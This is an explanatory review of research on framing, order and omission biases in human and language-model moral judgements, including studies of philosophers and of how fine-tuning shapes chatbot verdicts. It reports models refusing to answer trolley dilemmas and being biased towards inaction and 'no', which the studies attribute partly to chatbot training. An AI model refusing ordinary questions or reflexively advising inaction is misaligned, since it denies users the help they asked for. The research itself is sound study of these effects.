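# Reducing bias when people and machines evaluate moral judgements, and why it cannot be removed completely

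## What counts as a bias in a moral judgement?

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, an option or a person is right, wrong, permissible, better or to blame. People make such judgements, and so do language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Details that seem morally irrelevant, such as the wording of a question, the order of two cases or who is speaking, can change the verdicts of both. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried many ways to reduce these effects, with some success. None removes bias completely, partly because deciding which effects are biases requires a view on what ought to matter morally, and people disagree about that.

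404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an everyday example. Someone is on an important call when their roommate runs into a serious problem. Should they leave the call to help? A person who says yes will normally say no when asked the reverse, whether to stay on the call rather than help. A language model may well answer no to both questions. Its first answer means staying on the call and its second means leaving to help, even though the situation is the same.

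Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave people and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) dilemmas of this sort, adapted from Reddit posts. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two ways of asking, while the models' answers differed by 9.8 to 33.7 points. Those models are now old, but Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer ones in 23 configurations and found that the form of the question still affected the answers in every configuration.

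### Bias and noise

A bias occurs when something that, by a stated standard, should not affect verdicts consistently pushes them in the same direction. Noise is variation between repeated verdicts on the same case that has no consistent direction. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference with a shooting range in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*. One team is biased, with shots that land close together but away from the bull's-eye, perhaps because the gunsight is bent. Another is noisy, with shots scattered all round the bull's-eye. A team can also be both biased and noisy.

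Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, collected real verdicts of this kind by putting two well-known dilemmas to OpenAI models 100 times in each of several wordings. In the trolley case, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. The table gives the number of "yes" answers in 100 runs.

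| Model and dilemma | "Should I…?" | "Is it morally permissible to…?" | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, trolley | 100 | 100 | No scatter, no shift |
| GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | 7 | 92 | Little scatter, large shift |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2 (86 refusals) | 53 (no refusals) | Wide scatter in the second wording |
| GPT-4o, trolley | 14 (69 refusals or unclear answers) | 99 | Scatter in the first wording, and a large shift |

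Noise is easiest to see in o3-mini's result of 53, where the model answered "yes" about half the time to the same question in the same words. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's answers to the footbridge case hardly vary while the wording stays fixed, but they flip when the wording changes.

That flip is a bias only if the wording should not matter, which is open to doubt. It is permissible to give away a whole month's salary, but it does not follow that one should. A judge could likewise hold, without contradiction, that pushing is allowed and still advise against it. Himmelreich treats the rewordings as equivalent, and for GPT-4o on the trolley case he has a good reason to set the low figure aside, because the phrase "Should I" seems to have triggered safety refusals, which are not moral views. The numbers show that the verdict changed, but it takes further argument to establish whether it should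 have.

Even the amount of scatter is hard to measure. GPT-4o answered yes to the original trolley question in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. The rate was steady within each session, so ordinary random variation does not explain the drop. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters, though he cannot rule out other changes to the service.

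People's moral judgements are noisy too. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports a study in which participants rated the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. On average, 49% of participants gave a different rating the second time, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, which amounts to changing sides. These changes look much more like noise than like people changing their minds for reasons. The researchers' blog summary, *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), reports that the changes did not tend to persist when participants judged the dilemmas a third time, and that tests of reflective thinking did not predict who would change.

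### Three ways to identify a bias

Researchers test for bias in moral judgements by checking whether they differ between versions of a case that should be equivalent, depart from a stated moral standard, or depart from the verdicts of a reference group. The same verdict can count as biased on one test but not on another, so a study's findings can depend on which test it uses.

**Inconsistency.** A researcher can test for inconsistency without taking a view on the right answer, by writing two versions of a case that differ only in the feature under test (paired frames) and comparing the verdicts. A framing effect occurs when describing the same case differently changes the verdict, and an order effect occurs when changing the order of the cases or options does. Huang starts with the simplest pair, in which a yes to "do you approve?" should go with a no to "do you oppose?".

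Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built 218 paired cases on a similar principle in *OMIT the Action*. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to have them do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop them. Answering yes and then no is consistent, because both answers favour a quick death for the deer. Answering no and then yes is also consistent, because both favour leaving it alive. Two noes are inconsistent, because the deer suffers on in the first version and dies in the second, and the answers share only that the person asked does nothing. Two yeses are inconsistent too, because the deer dies in the first version and is left alive in the second, and the answers share only that the person asked intervenes.

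Kahneman and colleagues point out that anyone can measure noise from the back of a target, where the bull's-eye is out of sight. Paired frames, which present the same case in two wordings, can reveal bias in a similar way. If the judgements form two tight clusters, one for each wording, the clusters cannot both be centred on the right answer, whatever it is. At least one wording produces error, even if nobody can say which.

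The test has two weaknesses. A judge who is wrong in the same way every time passes it, as would a model that consistently left every deer in pain. The test also depends on the claim that the versions are equivalent, which some philosophers would reject for the deer because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it. That claim gets harder to defend as the edits become more substantial. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) reworked 2,939 dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where users ask strangers who was in the wrong, aiming to keep the moral conflict constant. Some of their edits change only the surface of the text, and it is hard to see why those should matter. Others have the narrator present themselves as a victim or admit to a pattern of behaviour, and a careful judge might want to weigh such an admission.

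A further difficulty with people is that many studies show each version to a different group. If 50% of one group approve and 60% of the other, perhaps only a tenth of people are sensitive to the wording, or perhaps 40% would switch to approving and 30% to disapproving, which gives the same ten-point gap. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between groups cannot show the extent of framing effects, and they gave both versions to the same people instead. Such a study needs a baseline for how often people change sides when the wording stays the same. If 14% do, then 14% changing sides after a rewording is no evidence of framing. Language models are much easier to test, because a researcher can give a model each version thousands of times in fresh sessions with no memory of the other version.

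To show that a judge is consistently wrong, a researcher has to say what the right judgement would be. According to a review of the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Kelly takes bias in general to be a systematic departure from a genuine norm, often the norm of treating like cases alike. For example, a referee is biased if he penalises one team for contact that he allows from the other.

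The reviewer objects that this is too broad. A referee who misunderstands one rule and gets it wrong equally often for both sides departs systematically from the rules of the game, but he is incompetent, not biased. This objection seems right. The narrower definition above avoids the problem because it requires an irrelevant feature, such as the player's team, to affect the call.

Most readers will first think of equal treatment as the standard, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people with different protected attributes (characteristics on which discrimination is normally unlawful). Every model preferred some people to others based on these attributes, and the open-source models leaned more strongly towards marginalised groups. All of these preferences are biases if such attributes must never count, but someone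 who thinks that people with a history of disadvantage deserve some priority would accept some of them. It is also possible to treat people equally badly. The reviewer of Kelly's book recalls a football coach who, according to one player, treated everyone like dogs.

This method therefore needs a standard that somebody is willing to state and defend, and it finds only breaches of that standard. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues describe the main candidates. Utilitarianism judges acts by how far their consequences promote well-being, deontology by whether they comply with moral rules, and virtue ethics by the character of the person acting. These theories conflict, so a verdict that is biased under one can be required under another. Ideal observer theory takes the standard from an imagined judge who is fully informed and impartial, but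 anyone using it still has to say what that judge would conclude. The theories do overlap, though. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out that although calling any factor irrelevant is itself part of a moral theory, some factors, such as how the person judging happens to feel at the time, are irrelevant on a very wide range of theories.

The most common way to evaluate language models' moral verdicts is to compare them with a reference group's. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 studies of models' moral competence and found that 52 (75%) compared verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of crowd workers or experts. Only 28 (41%) tested consistency. The comparison takes little work once the reference verdicts exist, and it doesn't require the researcher to choose a moral theory.

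Measuring how far a model departs from human judgement requires choosing a group of people to compare it with, and the choice is often poor. Clausen and colleagues examined 45 datasets for testing moral judgement and traced the vast majority back to three earlier ones, built mainly from Reddit posts and crowdsourced answers. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young men in North America. Studies that claim to compare a model with "human judgement" may therefore be comparing it with the judgement of that group.

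Comparing models with people can mislead even when the group of people is well chosen. Cheung and colleagues found that models were more altruistic than a representative sample of 285 Americans in problems that set self-interest against the common good, such as saving water in a drought. This is a bias relative to the sample, but by most moral standards it might be an improvement. A worse problem is that the comparison cannot reveal a bias that the models share with the people they are compared with. Participants in the same study also tended to favour inaction in moral dilemmas, though less than the models did, so the comparison shows only how much stronger the tendency was in the models.

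The format of a question can also distort the result. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on the exact questions, options and rating scales that human participants had already answered. This is the fair way to compare them, but the researchers acknowledge that the position or label of an option can sway a model, so some of any gap between machine and human verdicts may come from how the options were ordered or labelled. They ran supplementary checks for this.

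### How models are trained, and what people use them for

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that came next, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, whether it was written by a priest or a cynic. In fine-tuning, developers turn the model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good replies, then ask people which of several replies they prefer and adjust the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict people's preferences, then train the first to maximise the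 score the second gives its replies.

Fine-tuning gives a model most of its manner as a moral adviser, but a person comparing replies to one question during this process has no chance to notice that the model would contradict itself if the question were reversed. Maier, one of the researchers behind the roommate-style dilemmas, says in an interview with Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, that people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect biases like these and that developers need systematic tests for inconsistency. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* also describes models as brittle and inconsistent in moral dilemmas despite training meant to align them with chosen values.

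What counts as a fault also depends on the model's job. A model can give its own verdict, as when it screens content or acts as an agent for someone. It can act as a machine judge, grading the verdicts or reasoning of people or other models. It can predict what a group of people would say, and some researchers have proposed using models in place of participants in psychology experiments. Or it can advise a person who then decides. A model that predicts a group's verdicts should reproduce the group's biases, because its predictions would otherwise be inaccurate. The same biases would be a defect in an adviser. Comparison with a reference group is therefore the right test for a predictor but a doubtful one for an adviser.

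### Verdicts without an answer key

Some systematic errors can be identified without this argument. A pupil who forgets to carry a digit in every long multiplication will make the same kind of mistake each time, and anyone can find it with a calculator. This is possible because arithmetic has a ground truth, an independent record of correct answers to check results against.

Most moral verdicts cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Some cases are easy, and a model that denied that drivers should stop for pedestrians would be wrong on any reasonable view. But people seldom bring such cases to an adviser. Snoswell and colleagues argue that there is often no single correct answer where reasonable people can disagree, so scoring a model for accuracy assumes a correct answer that may not exist. Collecting more human answers does not solve this, because a survey of ten thousand people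 can accurately record what they think without showing whether they are right.

The idea of noise is also harder to apply to moral judgements. Olivier Sibony, who co-wrote the shooting-range comparison, told McKinsey Quarterly that noise means *unwanted* variability, and that the word "unwanted" matters. If two doctors give one patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. If two people disagree about whether a doctor may help that patient to die, one of them may be mistaken, or both views may be reasonable, and no test can settle the question.

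## Which biases do people bring to moral judgement, and does expertise remove them?

A person's moral verdict can depend on which of two cases they read first, which is harder to defend than reasonable disagreement between people about assisted dying. Psychologists have found many effects like this in ordinary people. The obvious remedies are careful thought and training, and professional moral philosophers have had plenty of both. Many have also taught or written about the cases that psychologists use. Several researchers have therefore tested whether philosophers are less biased than other people. On most of the evidence so far, they are only slightly less biased, if at all.

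### Four effects in ordinary people

Spranca, Minsk and Baron published the classic experiments on omission bias in 1991. In one of their stories, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. He recommends the dressing in one version, and in another he says nothing when the opponent chooses it himself. The player wants the same thing in both versions, yet many participants thought that recommending the dressing was worse than keeping quiet. People who weigh harms this way will tend to prefer inaction even when the outcomes of acting and not acting are swapped. As with the injured deer, some philosophers would defend that preference.

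The usual responses to the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, are much harder to defend. Participants are told that a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Some read that Programme A will save 200 people, while Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people will die under Programme A, while Programme B has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. The outcomes are the same, but people tend to choose Programme A when they read about lives saved and the riskier Programme B when they read about deaths. The standard explanation is that people treat lives saved as gains and deaths as losses, and will take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

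The order in which people read cases also affects their judgements. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) describes this effect in the trolley and footbridge cases. People who read the footbridge case first usually say that pushing someone off the bridge is wrong, and then judge diverting the trolley about as harshly. People who read the trolley case first usually accept diverting it, but do not then accept pushing. Order therefore changes verdicts on the trolley case much more than on the footbridge case.

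Finally, people may judge their own acts differently from other people's, which psychologists call the actor-observer effect. *Moral intuitions* (Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, 2013) tested this with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, and the captain offers to free the rest if the traveller will shoot one. Half the participants read that they were the traveller, and the other half read that the traveller was a man named Jim. The table gives the results for 40 undergraduates and 62 philosophers. It also gives results for the trolley case from 49 philosophers and from undergraduates in an earlier study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz.

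| Question and group | "You" | Someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Must the traveller shoot? Undergraduates | 19% yes | 53% yes |
| Must the traveller shoot? Philosophers | 36% yes | 9% yes |
| May the bystander divert the trolley? Undergraduates | 65% yes | 90% yes |
| May the bystander divert the trolley? Philosophers | 89% yes | 64% yes |

Philosophers and students both showed an effect here, but in opposite directions. Tobia and colleagues consider whether the philosophers might have had a good reason to judge themselves differently from Jim, such as a belief that they would act from better motives. They reply that anyone who says so has to show that philosophers believe this about themselves and that the belief is true.

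However, this effect has the weakest support of the four and may not exist. The samples were small, and 9% of half of 62 philosophers is about three people. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann looked for the effect in a much larger study. They did not find it in philosophers or laypeople, and concluded that it probably does not exist in either group.

### Order effects in philosophers

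Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared philosophers with academics from other fields and people without an advanced degree. Participants read pairs of cases in one order or the other and rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. Some pairs resembled the trolley and footbridge cases. Others tested moral luck, for instance by comparing a drunk driver who gets home safely with one who kills somebody. A third set compared acts with omissions, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer them your own.

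Order effects were similar in size in all three groups. They were no smaller among philosophers with a PhD and a specialism or competence in ethics, who should have been the hardest to sway.

The researchers then asked participants whether, in general, killing one person as a means of saving several is better than, worse than or the same as killing one as a side effect of saving several. Those who answer "worse" accept the doctrine of double effect, which many philosophers use to explain why someone may divert the trolley but not push anyone off the bridge. Every participant had already read all the cases, so the order of the cases should not have affected their answers. The table gives Schwitzgebel's figures for how many philosophers accepted the doctrine.

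| Philosophers and cases | Order that encourages different verdicts | Order that encourages equal verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| All philosophers, trolley-type pair | 62% | 46% |
| All philosophers, trolley-type and moral luck pairs combined | 70% | 28% |
| Ethics PhDs, both pairs combined | 62% | 29% |

Schwitzgebel thinks the philosophers chose a principle to fit verdicts that the order of the cases had already influenced. If he is right, philosophical training can make a bias harder to notice, because it helps people find a respectable principle for whatever verdict they have already reached. Non-philosophers' answers about the doctrine did not depend on the order, possibly because they did not see how the doctrine related to the cases.

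The results for other principles were mixed. Order also shifted philosophers' views on moral luck, but on acts and omissions it shifted only non-philosophers' views. The finding about principles needed to be replicated before anyone relied heavily on it.

### The 2015 study

Three years later the same researchers gave philosophers a better chance to avoid bias. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94% of whom had PhDs, with a similarly educated group of 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

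The researchers asked half of each group to reflect before answering, by considering arguments on both sides and imagining how they might respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait at least 15 seconds after they finished reading before they could answer. The instructions and the wait raised the median time on the first trolley-type case from 49 to 98 seconds.

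Every participant rated the trolley case along with either the footbridge case or a trapdoor case, in which pulling a lever drops one person into the vehicle's path. On a scale where 1 is extremely good, 4 is neutral and 7 is extremely bad, the trolley case averaged 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second, a medium-sized effect (0.62 standard deviations). Coming second changed the other averages less, from 5.5 to 5.2 for the footbridge case and from 4.8 to 4.3 for the trapdoor case.

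Order also affected whether people thought the two acts in a pair were equally bad. When the trolley case came first, 24% gave it the same rating as the footbridge case, compared with 45% when it came second. For the trapdoor case, the figures were 46% and 70%.

Neither philosophical training nor reflection detectably reduced these effects, although one analysis showed a slight trend towards smaller order effects in philosophers. The study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small reduction. Reflection did lead people to draw more distinctions between the cases. Among those who had to reflect, 39% rated the two acts equally, compared with 54% of the others.

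The disease problem produced a larger effect. One version had 800 lives at stake, and another, about a nuclear accident, had 600. On the first such problem they read, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% when they were worded in terms of lives saved. For other academics the figures were 83% and 43%. Again, reflection made no detectable difference.

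Some psychologists doubt that this is a mistake. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". If they do, the safe programme is better in the first wording than in the second, and switching makes sense. But the wording effect should then be just as strong in the second problem people read, because the sentences are the same. Instead, answers to the second problem moved towards those people gave to the opposite wording when they saw it first. Experts who knew the problem should also have known that the numbers were meant to be exact. Mandel's suggestion may still be true of some participants, but these two points make it unlikely to be the whole explanation.

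The 2015 study did not reproduce the most striking result from 2012. Philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect at almost the same rate whether the trolley case came first (59%) or second (62%). However, the new study differed in several ways, and only 66 of its philosophers were in conditions close to the original, too few for a proper comparison. There was some evidence that the cases philosophers read affected the principles they endorsed. Among those who had read the trapdoor case, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than harming them less personally, compared with 22% of those who had read the footbridge case. Still, the evidence that order shifts philosophers' verdicts on cases is much stronger than the evidence that it shifts their principles.

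### Were these fair tests of expertise?

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini finds the 2012 results puzzling. A philosopher who has taught the trolley problem for years should be able to repeat their earlier answer, which the order of questions in a survey cannot change. Since some philosophers evidently did not repeat their earlier answers, she looks for an explanation.

Some of the philosophers surveyed may not have been real experts, or may not have paid attention. Others may have known the cases but never settled on a view, and had to pick one for the survey. Rini points to another survey in which only 47.9% of philosophers simply accepted or rejected diverting the trolley, while the rest gave other answers, such as that they leaned one way or that there was no fact of the matter. None of these explanations counts against philosophers who do have settled views. The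 results would be a problem for those philosophers only if their views changed from one occasion to the next without their noticing.

Rini also distinguishes having better intuitions from using intuitions better. Philosophers may react to a case much as everyone else does but be better at recognising which reactions to discard. This resembles John Rawls's idea of a considered judgement, which a person makes with confidence and which stays stable over time. An experiment that records only first reactions cannot test for this skill.

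The 2015 study answers part of the objection. Of the philosophers in it, 77% said they were familiar with the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, 40% said they already had a stable opinion about them, and 20% claimed expertise. Order effects were no smaller in any of these groups. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two acts equally when the trolley case came first and 56% did when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers the shift was smaller, from 42% to 52%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman warn against giving that difference much weight, because there were few ethicists and many such comparisons, but it gives no sign that specialising in ethics reduces order effects.

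The weak point is that participants reported on the stability of their own opinions, and nobody checked what they had said in earlier years. Academics may not like to admit that their opinions about their own subject are unstable. Rini proposes following the same philosophers over time, asking how confident they are, and letting them answer that they have no settled view. She cites a study by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order had less effect on the judgements that non-philosophers were confident about. Low confidence may therefore help to identify judgements that are vulnerable to order effects, even if philosophers' claims to have stable opinions are unreliable.

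Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, defends the way moral philosophers normally work, partly by arguing that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios. This seems a fair point about philosophy as a discipline. A philosopher writing a paper can compare a case with a dozen others, spend months on it and then hear from critics, and no survey reproduces that. But because the defence relies heavily on comparison and criticism, it is less reassuring about an ethicist on a hospital committee who has to give an opinion the same afternoon.

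Later work has found at most a small advantage for experts. Horvath and Wiegmann tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects, including the disease wording and the addition of an irrelevant option. In one story, Carl can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated the claim that Carl should make the noise. For some, the claim ended by saying that this would result in the five being saved, and for others, that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The change of ending significantly shifted laypeople's ratings but not the philosophers'.

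Horvath and Wiegmann call this a genuine advantage for philosophers, though their evidence is weak. An effect can be statistically significant in one group but not in another even if the groups don't really differ. Across all five stories, the effect was somewhat larger in laypeople, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the discussion below their post, they also acknowledge that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for having tested several effects. The disease wording, the best known of the five, had the largest effect and still influenced the philosophers. Even if the advantage is real, they add, nobody can tell without an experiment which biases philosophers resist.

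### How many verdicts change?

*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) offers a different defence. It accepts that framing affects philosophers and laypeople alike, but argues that the evidence does not show moral intuitions to be unreliable enough to cause trouble for moral philosophy. A framing effect can be statistically significant even if most people would give the same verdict under either description. Rini similarly estimates that, among the philosophers in the early studies, about a quarter showed the actor-observer effect and order changed the views of 42% on double effect, so most were unaffected in each case.

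Those estimates are probably too low. Rini gets them by subtracting one group's percentage from the other's. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's argument about comparisons between groups implies that this gives only a minimum. For philosophers on the disease problem, figures of 79% and 32% mean that at least 47% would answer differently under the other wording, but as many as 89% might.

So the defence works better for some cases than for others. Most people condemn pushing someone off the footbridge wherever the case appears in the survey, but their verdicts on the disease problem are far less stable. A reader who knows only that most moral verdicts survive reframing can't tell whether a particular verdict does.

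The risk of error also grows with the number of verdicts an argument needs. Suppose a moral argument rests on five verdicts, each with an 80% chance of staying the same when the case is described differently. If the chances are independent, all five will stay the same only about a third of the time. An argument that needs just one of the five is much safer.

*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing affects how strongly people hold a moral intuition, and that this is a problem for moral philosophy even if the intuitions themselves are fairly stable. The strength of a judgement matters whenever someone has to weigh it against another. For example, a doctor may think that breaking a patient's confidence is wrong however the case is described, but still do it if one description makes it seem only slightly wrong.

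### What training and reflection can do

Philosophers have more faith in training than these experiments support. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training and experience help people acquire it. Training may well help people construct arguments, spot ambiguities and remember considerations that others miss, but there is little sign that it makes their verdicts less susceptible to the effects of wording and order.

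This is not limited to philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study that found intelligence analysts more prone to the framing effect in the disease problem than college students, and a review of many framing experiments that found no significant difference between types of participant. They also cite evidence that philosophers do unusually well on short mathematical puzzles with tempting wrong answers, so general skill at resisting a first impression evidently does not carry over to these moral cases.

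A likely reason is the lack of feedback. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, note that people develop expertise by adjusting what they do in response to accurate feedback, which is not available for moral judgements. A chess player who falls for a trap loses the game, but a philosopher whose verdict on the trolley case depends on what they read a minute earlier will usually never find out, and can keep making the same error.

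The 2015 experiment counts against the common advice to slow down and think of other ways to describe the problem. Participants who received that advice took about twice as long over the trolley cases and were just as biased. However, the experiment tested only brief reflection by people working alone. It does not show whether a week of discussion would reduce the bias, or whether people would ignore an inconsistency if shown both of their answers.

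Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that changing how the choice is presented, or training people with feedback and support from others, might work better. In the disease problem, changing the presentation could be as simple as stating both how many people will live and how many will die under each programme, so that nobody has to think of the other wording themselves.

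## Which biases do language models show when they judge moral cases?

Language models share some of people's biases, as one would expect given that they learn from text that people wrote. Their preference for inaction is stronger than people's. They also lean towards answering "no", a bias that people hardly show. Their verdicts can change with who narrates the story, where the instructions appear in the prompt and whether the case is about a man or a woman.

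### Doing nothing and answering "no"

Cheung and colleagues published four studies in June 2025. In the first three, they compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, asking the models either to give advice or to answer as a person would.

In the first study, 285 Americans and the models responded to 22 dilemmas. Nine were about self-interest and the common good, and in these the models were more altruistic than people. The other 13 set the overall benefits of an option against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide or whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. In these 13, the models chose inaction more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people.

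Dolan reports that the models leaned towards inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This preference does not seem to come from respect for moral rules, though such respect can favour inaction because many rules forbid acts and few forbid doing nothing. It is less clear whether the models were avoiding action or avoiding change. For instance, when asked about legalising a controversial practice that would benefit public health, they tended to recommend keeping things as they were, which is also what happens if nobody acts.

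The same preference may explain some of the models' altruism. 404 Media reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it required none, such as staying in a job that someone hates but that helps many people. If the two kinds of question were equally common, the models would seem much more altruistic overall, choosing the altruistic option about 75% of the time compared with about 50% for people, even though they were no more likely than people to choose it when it required action.

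A model that answers "no" to "Should I report my employer?" may be reluctant to act, or it may just tend to say no. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a second study in which they gave the models and 474 new participants logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models also had a bias towards "no". Huang later broke down this second bias further. The two biases favour the same answer when "no" means doing nothing, but they conflict when "no" means acting, and the advice then depends on which is stronger.

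In the third study, with 491 participants, the researchers used everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, such as whether to spend time with a partner or with friends. The models showed both biases again, but according to Dolan, people showed neither. This is slightly surprising, because omission bias is well established in people. The classic demonstrations of it, such as the tennis player and the salad dressing, involve causing serious harm, which everyday dilemmas like these usually don't. People's omission bias may therefore depend on the stakes in a way that the models' does not.

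### Pretraining or fine-tuning?

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. They tested a version with only pretraining, the version fine-tuned as a chatbot, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases.

Centaur is a better comparison than the pretrained model, because a model without fine-tuning often handles questions badly, and erratic answers can hide a bias. Centaur's training prepared it for this sort of question without producing the biases, so something specific to chatbot training seems to be responsible. Maier calls this paradoxical, since that training was meant to instil what the company and its users considered good behaviour. Perhaps the people who rate replies like cautious advice, and advice to leave things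 alone sounds cautious, but the study did not test this explanation.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, they argue that cognitive biases in language models come mainly from pretraining. Their evidence is an experiment they call cross-tuning, in which they fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two collections of example instructions and replies, Tulu-2 and Flan. If biases come from the fine-tuning data, the two models fine-tuned on Flan should have similar biases, but if they come from pretraining, the two versions of T5 should.

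The researchers measured each of 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. For example, to test whether an irrelevant number would pull the answer towards it, they asked what percentage of a budget the model would allocate to some purpose, either directly or after first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. They converted the difference between the answers into a score from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias and a negative score means an effect opposite to the usual human one.

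Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by fine-tuning data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other people had fine-tuned. However, 0.104 is a low score, so even grouping by pretrained model fits only loosely.

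The scores of the original models before and after fine-tuning help reconcile this result with Cheung and colleagues' result. The table shows three of these scores. The certainty effect is a tendency to overvalue sure outcomes. Belief bias is a tendency to judge an argument's logical validity by whether its conclusion is believable, and the researchers scored it separately for valid and invalid arguments.

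| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Before fine-tuning, every score was close to zero. Afterwards, most were much larger, and in two of the three rows the models had moved in opposite directions. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning data, most versions of each model kept their original direction on those two biases. Pretraining therefore seems to influence the direction of a model's bias, while fine-tuning makes the bias visible. Llama 3.1 could fit this account if its pretrained version had a disposition towards inaction that became visible only when Meta turned it into a chatbot.

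This is still a guess about the moral biases, because cross-tuning has not been tried on them. The 32 biases include related ones such as status quo bias, but they were tested in scenarios such as a quality assurance manager making a decision at a semiconductor company. The models were small, even by the standards of 2025. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned them only on example replies, whereas Maier suspects the training stage that uses people's ratings. OLMo and T5 also differ in both architecture and pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show which matters.

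The experiment also shows why comparisons between single models need caution. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. For some biases, one run produced a score near zero and another a much higher one. A difference between one chatbot and one Centaur could therefore be partly due to chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the omission bias itself, though, since Cheung and colleagues found it in models from three companies.

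### Changing how the story is told

Those studies used short dilemmas and mainly tested whether reversing the question reversed the answer. People who ask for advice usually tell a longer story, and can tell it in many ways. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used their 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole", all from January to March 2025, to test how much the way a story is told affects the verdict. They used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B as judges, all of which now have successors. Each model had to answer that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or that there was too little information to decide.

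Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote 11 edited versions of each post. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the story without the forum's language, either in the first person or in the third person with the narrator called "the main person". Persuasion edits added a short remark, such as a claim that everyone the narrator had talked to agreed with them. Two reviewers checked 100 of the edited posts and judged that all kept the central conflict.

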